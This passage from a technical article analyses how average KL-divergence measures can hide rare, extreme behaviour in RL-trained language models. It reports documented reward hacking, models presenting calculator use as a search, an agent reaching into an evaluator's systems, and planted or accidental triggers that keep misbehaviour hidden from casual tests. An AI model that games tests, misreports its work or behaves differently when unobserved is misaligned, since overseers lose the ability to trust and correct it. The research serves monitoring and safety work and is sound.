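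For any hypothesis about the trusted people, another program can make the same predictions until the event happens and then switch to pursuing reward almost optimally. Because the event has never happened, both programs fit all past data equally well. The switching program is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and a search for good plans. If that code takes k bits, the imitator must give the switching program at least 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the original.

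A policy can therefore copy the imitator exactly until the event and then act almost optimally, with a total divergence of at most k bits, or 0.69k nats. This bound holds however long the policy runs afterwards, even for the worst-case observations that Cohen and colleagues use to define divergence. If k were 100, the total would be at most 69 nats. If the event occurred in 1 deployment out of 10,000, it would add at most 0.007 nats to the average divergence per deployment.

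More training data helps very little. As the data covers more events, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. Its imitator is also impossible to compute, and a language model only loosely resembles it. In the conversation experiment, the teacher did switch to a simple behaviour that its reference had not ruled out, which supports part of the argument. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm another part, the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are nearly optimal. They blame the imitator more than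 the penalty, and suggest a more cautious imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it and asks a person for help when the hypotheses disagree. They leave open how to build a practical version.

### What training finds instead

The tilted optimum is where training would end if it worked perfectly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the tilt "an idealized form" of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and approximates it without training by sampling 8,192 responses to each prompt and reweighting them. Even this approximation cannot reach the far tail, because reweighting 8,192 responses can produce a divergence of at most ln(8,192), or 9.0 nats, on a prompt. The normal example requires twice that.

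The optimal policy in a context doesn't depend on how often that context occurs, but the effect of missing the optimum on the overall objective does. Dymetman shows that the shortfall in a context is β times the divergence of the policy from the tilted optimum. In the normal example, a policy that copies the reference in the unusual contexts falls short by 36 in each of them. This lowers the overall objective by 0.036 if they make up one context in 1,000, but by only 0.000036 if they make up one in a million, so training can improve the objective very little by getting such rare contexts right.

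Rare contexts also get few updates. The training objective of Schulman and colleagues weights each situation by how often the policy visits it, and other methods have a similar effect because they sample prompts in proportion to their frequency. A run of 1,500 steps with 128 prompts per step uses 192,000 prompts. A context that occurs in one of every 1,000 prompts would appear about 192 times, while one that occurs in one of every million would probably never appear.

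The policy must also sample an extreme action before it can learn from it. At 8 responses per visit, those 192 visits produce 1,536 responses. If the only rewarded action has a probability of one in a million, the chance of sampling it at least once is about 1 in 650. Graded rewards make the search easier. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and training on it raises the mean for the next eight. By repeating this, a policy can reach responses six standard deviations above its original mean, which it almost certainly would not find in one step.

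The formula also treats every context as a separate problem. Gölz and colleagues note that this assumes a policy flexible enough to take the best distribution of actions in each context, and that it leaves out generalization. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so what it learns on one input affects its behaviour on similar ones. An agent that learns to write its own tests in one unusual project may start doing so in ordinary projects, which would raise the average divergence and make the problem easier to notice. But a habit can also spread from common contexts to rare ones. An agent that learns to delete files that block its progress may do so in a project where those files are the only copy, even if training included no such project.

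When a network cannot represent the tilted optimum, training may produce a more extreme policy within a context. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, three of which pass. One policy passes 93 per cent of the time and stays close to the reference's mix of passing responses. Another passes 98 per cent of the time but gives a single response in 88 per cent of cases. Once β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective. A real network trained on the same kind of objective could move much further from the reference than passing every task requires.

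### How much training still uses the penalty

This applies most directly to training with a KL penalty to a reference, which has become less common. Lambert describes a move from adjustable penalties to small fixed ones, and then, in many recipes for reasoning models, to none. This is partly because these recipes check correctness automatically, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimization than using reward models. The training code open-instruct still has a fixed penalty weight, β, of 0.05. GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up learning, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Companies that don't publish their recipes may do something different.

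Without the penalty, divergence from the reference doesn't lower the objective in any context, common or rare. With pass/fail rewards, every policy that always passes gets the same score. Dymetman points out that, among these policies, one that keeps the reference's variety scores no higher than one that always gives the same answer. The training process determines how far the policy moves and in which contexts.

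Many developers now limit how far a policy drifts from the one that generated the latest batch of responses. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty of this kind kept GRPO stable when rewards were sparse and came only at the end of a task. Without it, the error rate rose during training. For long tasks with tools, Lambert describes methods that ignore tokens on which the current policy differs too much from the one that generated them. These limits reset with each batch, so many small permitted steps can move a policy arbitrarily far from its original reference.

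## What has been measured: changes across tokens, tasks and prompts

Researchers have looked for changes concentrated in a few tokens of a response, a few tasks in a test suite or a few user prompts. The evidence is best for tokens, because two groups have computed how far a trained model diverges from its reference model at each token. For tasks and prompts, most published figures are rates of misbehaviour, which are weaker evidence about divergence.

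### Most tokens barely change

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), led by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, studied Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used two trained versions. SimpleRL was trained with GRPO under fairly tight constraints. DAPO was trained with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in each update. Each trained model made 32 attempts at every problem in the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. At each token of these attempts, the researchers compared the next-token probabilities of the base and trained models given the same preceding text.

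Meng and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. This measure averages the two models' probabilities, computes each model's KL divergence from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. It is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats. They counted a position as highly divergent if its Jensen–Shannon divergence was above 0.1. A coding assistant that used to edit the failing test 10 per cent of the time and now does so half the time would only just qualify, at 0.102.

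The divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. This is partly expected, because many tokens in a mathematical answer leave little room for choice, and the models were already confident at most of the unchanged positions. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed far more positions in the same base model, so not all further training produces such sparse changes. The sparsity also doesn't depend on a KL penalty, since DAPO has none.

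Meng and colleagues compared two DAPO runs on a smaller mathematics model. One run stopped rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the increase reached 28 per cent in an update, and the other stopped at 20 per cent. The run with the stricter 20 per cent limit changed fewer positions, but its largest divergences were higher. In a separate analysis of one run, the 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence grew faster than the lower percentiles during training, so the change became more concentrated.

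To test whether the few changed tokens mattered, the researchers let one model write an answer and swapped in the other model's choice where the two diverged by more than a set threshold. They capped the number of swaps and raised the cap in steps. The table shows the results for AIME 2024, excluding swaps in which both models chose the same token.

| Model writing the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
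|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

With 38 of its tokens swapped for SimpleRL's, the base model did about as well as SimpleRL. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps, so no single token accounts for the gain. Some gain was bound to occur, because a base model that takes the trained model's choice wherever the two differ noticeably becomes a near copy of it, but the small number of swaps needed is informative. If SimpleRL diverged from the base model by 1 nat at each of those 38 tokens and matched it elsewhere, the average over the whole answer would be 0.039 nats per token.

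### A sparse change need not be an extreme one

At highly divergent positions, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. In about 30 per cent of cases it was already the base model's top token, and training had only changed its probability. The base model gave it a probability below 1 in 100 in about 5 per cent of cases for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly selects among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

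At most 17 per cent of DAPO's positions diverged noticeably, so the unlikely favourites made up less than 1 per cent of all positions. In an answer of 3,600 tokens, roughly the length in the DAPO swap experiment, that could still be as many as 30 tokens.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also poorly suited to finding extreme choices. If a trained model always picks a token that the base model picks once in 100 tries, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.665 nats and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats. If the base model picks the token once in a million tries, they are 0.693 and 13.8 nats. Meng and colleagues wanted a bounded measure partly so that extreme values would not dominate their totals, which suits a study of typical changes.

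A response can be extreme even if none of its tokens is. Ten successive choices, each with a probability of one quarter under the reference, occur together about once in a million tries. Since any long sequence is improbable, it is better to compare responses by their scores. With pass/fail scoring, the tail rank of a correct answer is the base model's pass rate on that problem. Those pass rates averaged about 0.08 on AIME 2024, far above one in a million, but that average can include problems that the base model almost never solves.

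The training method also affects how far a trained model moves into the reference's tail. In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) applied the same measurement to three methods, using 30 problems that the base model had solved at most twice in eight attempts. For two of the methods, GRPO and RLSD, the results resembled the earlier ones. About 80 per cent of the base model's top candidates remained top candidates after training, even at highly divergent positions.

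The paper also introduces the third method, RLRT, which compares the model with a copy of itself that has been shown a correct solution. When the model reaches the right answer, RLRT gives extra credit to the tokens that had a lower probability under the copy than under the model. After this training, only about half of the model's top 20 candidates at highly divergent positions were in the base model's top 20. The model's top candidate had a base probability below 1 in 1,000 more than ten times as often as with the other methods. If the model always chose such a token at a given position, the KL divergence there would be at least 6.9 nats.

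Those unlikely choices accompanied better results. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, RLRT reached 27.9 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, against 19.8 per cent for GRPO. A choice with very low probability under the base model is not harmful in itself, and here a checker could confirm the answers. GRPO kept to choices that were likely under the base model, but a developer cannot assume that a new training method will do the same.

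Both groups pooled the token positions from all their problems. They found that the changes from training are concentrated within responses, but they did not test whether they are also concentrated on certain prompts.

### Cheating rates differ enormously between tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported a clear example of a low average hiding a high rate on some tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks, but in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a suite of research engineering tasks in machine learning. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run.

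Only per-task rates can distinguish a model that cheats occasionally on every task from one that always cheats on 1 task in 143. The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If METR had combined the suites with nine HCAST runs for every RE-Bench run, it would have reported about 3.6 per cent, which does not match the rate for either suite.

Agents on RE-Bench try to raise a numerical score and can usually run the scoring code themselves, which probably makes its flaws easier to find. Instructions made less difference than the task did. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the reward-hacking rates METR found with different prompts. The rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt, and also when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 70 per cent when METR asked the model not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's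 designer had probably intended.

By 2026, models cheated often enough on some tasks to make measurements of their abilities unreliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, because on several of the long tasks every run that could have provided data was a cheating attempt.

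Other figures for 2026 vary widely. Rogero cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of the coding benchmark MirrorCode. The software company Cursor judged that 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro came from finding a known solution. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for models that oversold their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2 per cent as severe. These figures measure different things, so they don't show a trend, and a single "reward-hacking rate" would mean little without the name of the test.

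A cheating rate also treats mild and severe cheating alike. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests in which models hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, and more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less. The worst case came from a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. In a table of cheating rates, that run counts the same as one in which a model searched the web for the answer.

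### Comparing models before and after training

To link cheating to training, researchers also need the model's cheating rate before training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models in eight settings. In one setting, a model recording sales could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a coding problem came with an incorrect test that no honest solution would pass.

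The later model in each of the four pairs had undergone reinforcement learning for reasoning, and it cheated more often overall, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. The average relative rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings but only 43 per cent in the others, possibly because the training data for these models included many coding problems. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat.

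In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as analysing logs and building data pipelines. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model but differ in their later training. V3, trained mainly by imitation, cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, cheated in 13.9 per cent. Their training differed in other ways too, so Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

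Cheating rates depended on task difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, but cheated in 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of cases, respectively, on harder variants that offered the same opportunities to cheat. These increases are too small to be statistically reliable for either model alone, though none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder variants. When Thaman linked steps into longer chains, cheating rose sharply at the fifth step. In every family of tasks, this was the first step the agent could not check for itself, because the grader used hidden data. A safety test made of short, easy tasks would have missed most of this cheating.

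### Habits that appeared in ordinary use

Researchers often choose benchmark tasks because they expect problems there. Records of ordinary use come closer to the average over user requests that developers report.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 developed a habit that the company calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI traced the habit to a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of web tools. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which had new models answer past conversations, reports that calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5-series models it studied. OpenAI found no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic it analysed. It later tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for the habit, under the label "Uses Calculator Tool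 to Avoid Citations".

In that model's system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 per cent of outputs would comply with its harassment policy. That leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs, which could be spread over many prompts or concentrated in a few.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and breaks down this harmless habit by prompt. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose again with GPT-5.4. The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

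The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other response. This is a strong concentration in a small set of contexts, and it matches the place where OpenAI applied the reward. (The 2.5 per cent is the share of user traffic, which may differ from the share of training prompts that carried the reward.)

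But when OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, if mentions tripled with the prompt from 780 to 2,340 per 100,000 responses, they would rise from 10 to 30 without it. With 2.5 per cent of traffic under the prompt, two-thirds of the extra mentions would still come from Nerdy responses.

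OpenAI suspects that its data pipeline helped spread the habit of mentioning goblins. It reused model outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. A change that starts in a few contexts can thus become general. The word "goblin" was easy to search for, but an unsafe action that a model can carry out in many ways would be much harder to count.

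### From behaviour rates to divergence

Meng et al. and Kim et al. measured divergence from a reference. METR, AISI, Nishimura-Gasparian et al., Thaman and OpenAI measured only how often models behaved in certain ways. Such a rate still sets a minimum for the average divergence if someone has also measured it for the reference on the same tasks.

Sorting responses into "cheated" and "did not cheat" is a form of pooling, so it cannot raise the measured divergence. The earlier formula therefore gives the smallest possible divergence, p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)], where p is now the policy's cheating rate and q is the reference's.

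Thaman's cheating rates were 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. With V3 as the reference, these rates imply a divergence of at least 0.31 nats per task. On the hard variants, the rates rose to 3.9 and 22.3 per cent, but the minimum divergence fell to 0.22 nats because V3 also cheated more, so cheating distinguished the two models less. The true divergences are probably much larger, since the models also differ in style and in how they solve problems honestly.

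Rates for groups of tasks can also show whether a change is concentrated. Thaman gives rates for four families of tasks. Applying the formula to each family and averaging the results gives 0.314 nats, compared with 0.313 from the overall rates. The figures are close because R1-Zero's extra cheating was spread almost evenly across the families, from 12.1 per cent in the lowest to 15.8 per cent in the highest. If all the extra cheating had been in one family, the average would have been 0.52 nats. This suggests that reinforcement learning gave R1-Zero a broad tendency to cheat, though the cheating could still be concentrated in certain tasks within each family.

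The formula can't be used without a rate for the reference model. METR's figures for o3 show that its cheating was concentrated in certain tasks, but they don't show that training caused this concentration. If an earlier version of the model also cheated in every run of the worst task, the two versions might barely diverge on that task. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and the models that AISI tested also lack a reference rate for comparison.

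The models that never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks could still have a true cheating rate of up to 1.3 per cent, given the number of runs. A reference rate of zero would make the divergence infinite if the policy ever cheated. With a reference rate of 1.3 per cent, a policy that cheats 5 per cent of the time has a minimum divergence of only 0.03 nats.

A behaviour rate doesn't put an upper limit on how much two models differ. Two models that cheat equally often might cheat on entirely different tasks, or differ in some way that nobody counted. A rate also doesn't show how far into the tail of the distribution each act ranks.

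### Models with a planted trigger

Experiments with planted triggers show that a language model can behave normally on almost every input and very differently on a chosen few. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The triggered behaviour often survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

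When a date triggers a behaviour, the average divergence can rise without any change to the model, because more prompts carry that date as time passes. Suppose the reference model inserts a flaw in 1 per cent of its programs, and the trained model always inserts one when it sees a particular future year. The divergence on each prompt with that year is at least 4.6 nats. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 mentions the year, these prompts add about 0.0005 nats to the average. Once the year arrives and every prompt carries the new date, the average is at least 4.6 nats.

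Hubinger and colleagues planted their trigger on purpose, so their experiment is not evidence that ordinary training creates one. There is some evidence that training can produce a looser kind of trigger by accident. Rogero describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models learned to reward hack and then became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Nobody had chosen a trigger, but the kind of task acted as one, so a test made up of casual chats would have missed the behaviour. Rogero also cites *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński and colleagues, on how common remedies can hide such behaviour until certain cues appear in the context.

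## Measuring divergence context by context

An average divergence is the mean of a list with one value for each context, and developers usually report the mean without the list. Producing the list takes five steps for a language model and its reference:

1. Choose the contexts, such as a random 10,000 prompts from a week of use.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the policy.
3. Run both models on each response. At every token, compute the KL divergence between their probabilities for the whole vocabulary, given the text so far.
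4. Add up these values along each response, then average the totals for each prompt.
5. Store one value per prompt, together with the responses.

By the chain rule, the value for each prompt is correct on average. For an agent, the context can be the start of a task. Step 3 then skips any text from tools, because a tool gives the same output whichever model called it.

Amini and colleagues show that the computation needed for the sum over the vocabulary grows no faster than the computation needed to sample the responses. The sum requires both models' full next-token probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot get for a closed model.

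### What sampled tokens miss

Many training programs skip the full sum and use only the probabilities of the token that the policy sampled. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes three such estimators. The first is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. The second reduces noise by adding the inverse of the probability ratio to that log and subtracting one. The third is half the square of the log ratio.

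Suppose that at one token in a response, the policy starts an unusual course of action 1 per cent of the time, and the reference does so once in a million tries. If the two models agree everywhere else, the true divergence is 0.082 nats.

| Estimator | Value in 99 responses out of 100 | Value in the other response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | −0.010 | 9.21 | 0.082 |
| Log ratio with correction | 0.00005 | 8.21 | 0.082 |
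| Half the squared log ratio | 0.00005 | 42.4 | 0.42 |
| Full vocabulary | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

With 20 responses, there is an 82 per cent chance that none takes the unusual course. In that case, all three sampled estimates are close to zero or negative. The full sum gives the right answer from the first response, because it includes the tokens that the policy could have chosen but did not. It still misses any differences that arise only after the unusual course has begun.

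Amini and colleagues measured the noise in divergence estimates on 512 movie-review prompts, using a small model trained to write positive reviews. The mean divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation of that mean was 0.16 when estimated from log ratios and 0.11 when estimated using the full vocabulary. If the errors on different prompts are independent, the standard deviation for a typical prompt is about 23 times larger (the square root of 512), or 3.6 and 2.5 nats. One response per prompt can therefore be enough to estimate the average well, even though the estimates for individual prompts are very poor.

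The corrected log ratio did far worse in that test, with a mean of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. The inverse ratio becomes enormous when the policy writes something it now almost never writes but the reference often writes, such as a negative review. Tang and Munos found the same estimator more accurate than the plain log ratio in a small artificial test, so its reliability depends on the prompt and on how far the policy has moved.

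A good estimate of the divergence can also make a bad penalty. Training needs the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights, and differentiating a correct estimate often gives the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines the plain and corrected log ratios, each added either to the reward or to the training loss. Of these four combinations, only the plain log ratio in the reward gives the right gradient on average.

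GRPO popularized putting the corrected log ratio in the loss. Tang and Munos show that this pushes the policy to reduce the divergence with the two policies swapped, which weights each action by the reference's probability. If a policy has a 50% chance of taking an action that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, the divergence is 6.2 nats in the intended order but only 0.69 in the swapped order. The swapped divergence would still be 0.69 if the reference's chance were one in a billion. A developer could therefore log the intended divergence while training against one that barely depends on how rare the action is under the reference.

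### Who writes the text, and how long it is

The text before each token should be sampled from the policy. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. The reference opens the backup folder once in 1,000 tries and, after opening it, deletes the contents once in 1,000 tries. The policy always does both. Along the policy's own runs, each step adds 6.9 nats to the divergence, for a total of 13.8. Along the reference's runs, the first step also adds 6.9 nats, but the second adds only 0.007 on average, because one run in 1,000 reaches the folder.

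Using text from the reference is convenient because the same responses can be used for many policies. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this when penalizing a method that changes a model's outputs by adding vectors to its internal state. They prove that the resulting error in the penalty's gradient shrinks quickly as the vectors get smaller, but they don't guarantee accuracy for large changes. The shortcut is safest in contexts where the policy has hardly changed, which are the ones of least concern.

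Length matters too, because it affects which responses come out on top:

| Response | Total | Mean per token | Largest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-token greeting, 0.1 nats at every token | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 500-token answer, 6.9 nats at one token | 6.9 | 0.014 | 6.9 |
| 5,000-token report, 0.002 nats at every token | 10 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Ranking by total divergence tends to put long responses first, while ranking by the per-token mean tends to put short ones first. Only the largest single-token divergence ranks the 500-token answer first, but it would miss a policy that makes ten mildly unusual choices in a row. All three figures come from the same computation, so there is little reason to store only one.

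### Five summaries of the same list

Suppose 99.9 per cent of contexts have a divergence of 0.125 nats and the other 0.1 per cent have 18 nats, as in the earlier example with normally distributed rewards. The table compares this population with one where every context has 0.125 nats.

| Summary | Without the rare contexts | With the rare contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| Median | 0.125 | 0.125 |
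| 99th percentile | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Tail average, top 1% | 0.125 | 1.91 |
| Maximum | 0.125 | 18 |

The 99th percentile is the same in both columns because it depends only on where the top 1 per cent begins, and nine-tenths of that top 1 per cent consists of ordinary contexts here. The values above that point could be 18 or 18,000 without changing it. A percentile can detect the rare group only if it lies above the 99.9th, and nobody knows in advance how rare the group is.

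The tail average uses the size of each divergence in the tail. In a list of 10,000 contexts that matches the population, the top 100 contain 10 at 18 nats and 90 at 0.125, so the tail average is 1.91 nats. Averaging over only the top 1 per cent makes the rare group count 100 times as much as in the mean, but the result still barely reflects a very rare group. If only one context in a million had a divergence of 18 nats, the tail average would be 0.127 nats, while the maximum would still be 18.

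Noise affects the tail average and the maximum much more than the mean, because the highest estimates tend to have the largest upward errors. Suppose every context has a true divergence of 0.125 nats, and we estimate each from the log ratio of a single response. If rewards are normally distributed, these estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. About 40 per cent of them are negative, and the top 1 per cent average 1.46 nats, which looks much like the rare group in the table. With 100 responses per context, the false tail average falls to 0.26 nats. Another remedy is to pick the top contexts using half of the responses and measure them with the other half.

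Real lists also have harmless responses at the top, such as the fixed polite reply in the earlier example, at 69 nats. Someone has to read or score the responses at the top of the list to find out whether the policy did anything extreme.

### The largest divergence in any context

The maximum has a firmer basis in theory than the mean. Schulman and colleagues proved that when an update changes a policy,

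new expected reward ≥ predicted expected reward − C × (largest divergence in any state)

Here C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)². The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and ε is the most that any single action can raise or lower the expected reward. If γ is 0.99, C is 39,600ε. If the largest divergence were 0.01 nats, the guaranteed reward would then fall by 396ε, so a developer who followed the formula could take only tiny steps.

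They therefore replaced this penalty with a limit on the mean divergence. They could test a limit on the maximum only on the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, using a policy with six parameters. The policy learned somewhat more slowly with that limit than with a limit on the mean. This is only weak evidence that the two limits are interchangeable for a language model.

Training methods for language models make similar substitutions. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same guarantee but replaces the maximum over prompts with an average over the batch "for tractability". According to *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO and the older method PPO drop the divergence limit and instead clip the probability ratio of each sampled token. The same paper argues for stricter limits on changes to early tokens because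 those changes affect all the tokens that follow.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that a limit on the average divergence also limits how much an update can reduce expected reward. But expected reward is itself an average, so the theorem doesn't rule out a disastrous choice in a rare state.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) proves that the expected total divergence over a response cannot alone bound the largest divergence at a single token, because a context can be so rare that even a large divergence there adds almost nothing to the expected total.

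Their method restores the maximum, but only over text that the model samples. It compares the model in training with the one that generated the latest batch, and leaves out any response in which a single token's divergence exceeds a threshold. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, neither a threshold of 0.1 nats on the largest token divergence nor one of 0.002 on the mean kept training stable alone, but using both did. The first threshold caught outliers and the second limited gradual drift.

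The guarantee behind the method is weaker than this success suggests. It requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, but the check covers only the sampled ones. Li and colleagues treat a high acceptance rate as evidence that the limit holds everywhere, but they also show that even a tiny fraction of rejected responses can matter a great deal. The bound is also loose. For 4,096-token responses with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token, and a largest possible reward of 1, the older theory allows the predicted improvement to be wrong by up to 1,677, and Li and colleagues' improved bound reduces this to 4.1.

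For each possible sequence of observations, Cohen and colleagues compute the divergence between the two policies over all the agent's actions, and they use the largest value as their measure. Observations are everything that reaches the agent from outside, such as user messages and tool outputs. A limit on this measure therefore limits how much the policies can differ, whatever the agent observes.

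Suppose that in 1 deployment out of 10,000, an agent receives a certain message and takes an action that the reference would take once in a million tries. The average divergence is 0.0014 nats, but the maximum is 13.8. A limit of 1 nat on the average would let the agent take the action every time the message arrived. The same limit on the maximum would allow it at most 9.5 per cent of the time, however rare the message was. A limit of 10 nats on the maximum would still allow it 76 per cent of the time, so the limit must be strict to be of much use.

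Nobody can compute such a maximum for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. The largest divergence in a sample of prompts is, apart from noise, a lower bound on the true maximum, and it tends to rise as the sample grows.

One faulty measurement can also determine the maximum. Li and colleagues describe models that route each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference between two programs running the same model can change the route and lower a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. That gives a divergence of at least 5.9 nats between a model and itself. Anyone who reports a maximum should first recompute it with both models running on the same software.

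### Divergences that grow faster with extremes

An average can still give extreme choices a large weight if it uses chi-squared divergence instead of KL. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million choice in 1 out of 10,000 contexts, the average was about 100 for chi-squared and 0.0014 for KL.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward model. They change one line of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so that it also penalizes chi-squared divergence. How much data their method needs depends on how well the reference covers the policy they hope to match. Methods without this kind of caution need data that covers every policy they might choose.

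The change matters most in contexts where rewards vary widely. An action's probability ratio grows exponentially with its reward under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a pure chi-squared penalty, which also gives no probability to actions below some reward. In the example with normal rewards, a chi-squared penalty that shifts choices by about half a standard deviation in common contexts shifts them by 1.6 standard deviations in the rare ones, compared with 6 under KL. The typical choice in the rare contexts then falls in the reference's top 1 in 20 instead of its top one in a billion, but mean reward there rises by 20 instead of 72.

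Chi-squared divergence has a serious drawback as a metric to monitor when responses are long. It is about 10³⁰ for the fixed polite reply, so even if only one prompt in a million triggered this harmless habit, those prompts would dominate the average.

Taking a logarithm makes the numbers manageable, but the result depends on whether it is taken before or after averaging. When the one-in-a-million choice occurs in 1 context out of 10,000, averaging chi-squared over the contexts and then taking the logarithm of one plus the average gives 4.6. Taking the logarithm of one plus chi-squared in each context and then averaging gives 0.0014, the same as KL.

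### Comparing the situations that policies reach

Small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) demonstrates this with simulated diabetes patients. A policy doses insulin and is trained on a proxy reward, a score that puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. One policy's doses stayed close to those of the base policy (the paper's term for the reference), except that it was more likely to give slightly less insulin. Over time, the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

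A low mean divergence per step can hide this, but the total for the whole run should show it. At 0.01 nats per step, 1,000 steps add up to 10 nats. Looking only at glucose levels pools runs that share the same levels, so the levels cannot diverge by more than the whole runs do. If the levels are vastly different, the total must be large.

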